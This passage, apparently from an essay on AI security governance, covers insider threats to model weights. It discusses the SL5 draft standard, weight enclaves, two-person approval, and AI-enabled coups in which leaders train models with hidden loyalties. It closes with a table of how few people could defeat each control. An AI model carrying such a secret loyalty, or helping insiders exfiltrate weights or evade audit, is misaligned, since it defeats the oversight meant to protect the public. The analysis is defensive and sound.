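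The levels mainly rank attackers by skill and resources. A chief executive who gives an order needs neither, so a developer could have excellent defenses against foreign spies and still be vulnerable to her.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote a first set of detailed requirements for the top level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft published in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed but do not necessarily endorse the whole draft. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

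The draft requires two authorized people to approve privileged commands, especially those involving protected models or the keys that encrypt them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a "custodian" who has passed the strictest vetting. The company can enforce the rule with an approval workflow or by splitting a key.

Thiergart and colleagues do not name Global Administrators, AWS root users or any similar role. They let each company decide which commands need two people. A company could therefore require two people for every command that touches the weights and still let one person alone edit the list of approvers.

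Under the draft, the whole protected network is also cut off from the internet. An internet-based identity provider could not serve it, so the company would have to run one inside the network. That provider's administrator would be a super-administrator unless the company also required a second person for changes to roles and sign-in rules.

Protected weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of this network whose outgoing connections have a physical speed limit. The time needed to copy a model out is

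T = S / R

where S is the size of the weights and R is the highest speed the hardware allows. For example, 2 terabytes of weights at 1 megabyte per second would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. At a tenth of that speed, it would take more than seven months. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled on a limit, and the method works only if the weights are much larger than the results that researchers need to take out.

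A speed limit built into hardware has a great advantage over the network rules in most clouds, because an administrator can't raise it by changing a setting. Somebody would have to alter the equipment, in a room that nobody may enter alone. The limit does not stop someone from misusing the model inside the enclave or damaging a training run.

These protections would make researchers' work harder. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, and all code has to pass tests and be signed before it runs there. Researchers could still experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network, but without direct access to protected weights.

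The draft also relies heavily on the company's own management. The chief security officer or a site security manager would certify that a building meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance, and they doubt that private background checks can match a government's. Government help might improve the vetting, but the developer would then have to trust that government too.

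### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes and transfers by people inside and outside the company. The law largely lets developers choose their own controls, so a developer might comply by describing its approvals and monitoring in general terms, without revealing who can change the approval system.

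Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should guard against insiders. To find out whether one person could take over a developer's systems, a regulator would have to ask a more specific question, such as how many people can appoint a Global Administrator or change the list of approvers.

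Laws that protect whistleblowers may matter as much as security rules, because an approver who fears dismissal is less likely to refuse an order. An engineer who saw a secret change to a training run might also be the only person able to report it. McKay notes in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, his article on OpenAI's 2024 description of its security, that current and former employees of leading AI companies had called for stronger whistleblower protections the day before. SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

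### Using AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain why an order from a developer's leaders could be dangerous. In the past, people seizing power needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, who could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI might do their work. A leader could then rely on AI systems that obey only her, or keep the most powerful systems for a small group.

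She could also have a model trained to serve her secretly. If other organizations used the model, or if it helped to train its successors, the hidden loyalty could spread beyond the company. She would not need technical access herself if a super-administrator did as she asked. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that bind a developer's leaders, monitoring of how staff use models internally, and audits for hidden loyalties.

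This argument faces serious objections. It depends on AI that can replace very large numbers of people, including in institutions that the leader does not control. Governments and rival companies might use similar systems to resist. Many employees would also have to fail to notice the plan or stay silent, although fewer need to know as AI does more of the work.

Another objection is that outside approvers would themselves become powerful. They could block an urgent repair, as Terry Childs blocked San Francisco's managers, or a government could pressure them to gain influence over the company. These risks are a better reason to require several approvers from different organizations, and to plan for their absence, than to leave the chief executive unrestrained, since independent approval also protects the company against thieves and dishonest engineers.

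### Residual trust at the hypothetical developer

Suppose the hypothetical developer adopts the best controls available. Priya and Tom can take a top role in Entra ID or the AWS management account only for a short period, and only after someone outside the company approves. Two people, one of them an outsider, share each emergency account and the management account's root credentials. AWS runs the cluster's control plane, and an outside auditor continuously receives a copy of the logs.

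The developer encrypts its weights and releases the key only to machines running approved software. Three of five outside officers must agree to any change to the rules for approving software. Under those rules, two engineers can approve daily changes to training code.

The table estimates how much trust this design still requires. The numbers come from the approval rules and do not measure how likely anyone is to be dishonest.

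| Layer | Who could still defeat it | How many must collude | Who outside would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | An administrator and the outside approver, or the two holders of an emergency account | 2, or 1 administrator who deceives the approver | The auditor, from role changes and sign-ins |
| Cloud organization | An administrator and the approver, the two holders of the root credentials, or an officer who persuades AWS to restore access | 2, or 1 person who deceives the approver or AWS | The auditor, and AWS if it handled a recovery |
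| Cluster | A cloud administrator who gets approval and creates a second cluster | 2, or 1 who deceives the approver | The auditor would see the new cluster, but not everything its programs did |
| Training code | An engineer and a reviewer | 2, or 1 who hides the purpose of a change | Possibly nobody, unless outsiders test the model |
| Model weights | Three officers who change the rules, or two engineers who approve a program that copies the weights | 3 officers or 2 engineers | Witnesses to the officers' decision, or a network provider that sees unusual traffic |
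| Logs | An administrator and the approver for future records; the auditor as well for past ones | 2 for future records, 3 for past ones | The auditor if records stop, but perhaps nobody if one account's records are missing |
| Cloud provider and hardware | People who control signed updates or can tamper with the machines | Probably several, but no reliable public figure exists | Possibly nobody outside the provider |
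| Outside approvers and officers | Whoever can replace them, such as a majority of the board | A majority of the board | The people replaced, if they are free to speak |

A group that wants a particular result, such as a copy of the weights, will choose the route that needs the fewest people. If there are n routes and route i needs cᵢ people, the number who must collude is

c = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

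For the weights, c is 2, because two engineers can approve a program that copies the files. Changing the rules takes three officers, but the engineers don't need to change them, so raising that threshold to four would not help. A physical speed limit like the one in the SL5 draft would help, because the engineers would have to keep copying for weeks or months without anyone noticing.

The speed limit would not stop those two engineers from secretly changing what the model learns, because nothing unusual has to leave the building. If both report to the chief executive, she could order the change without asking Priya, Tom or any of the outside officers. The auditor's copy of the logs would show a routine change with both required approvals.
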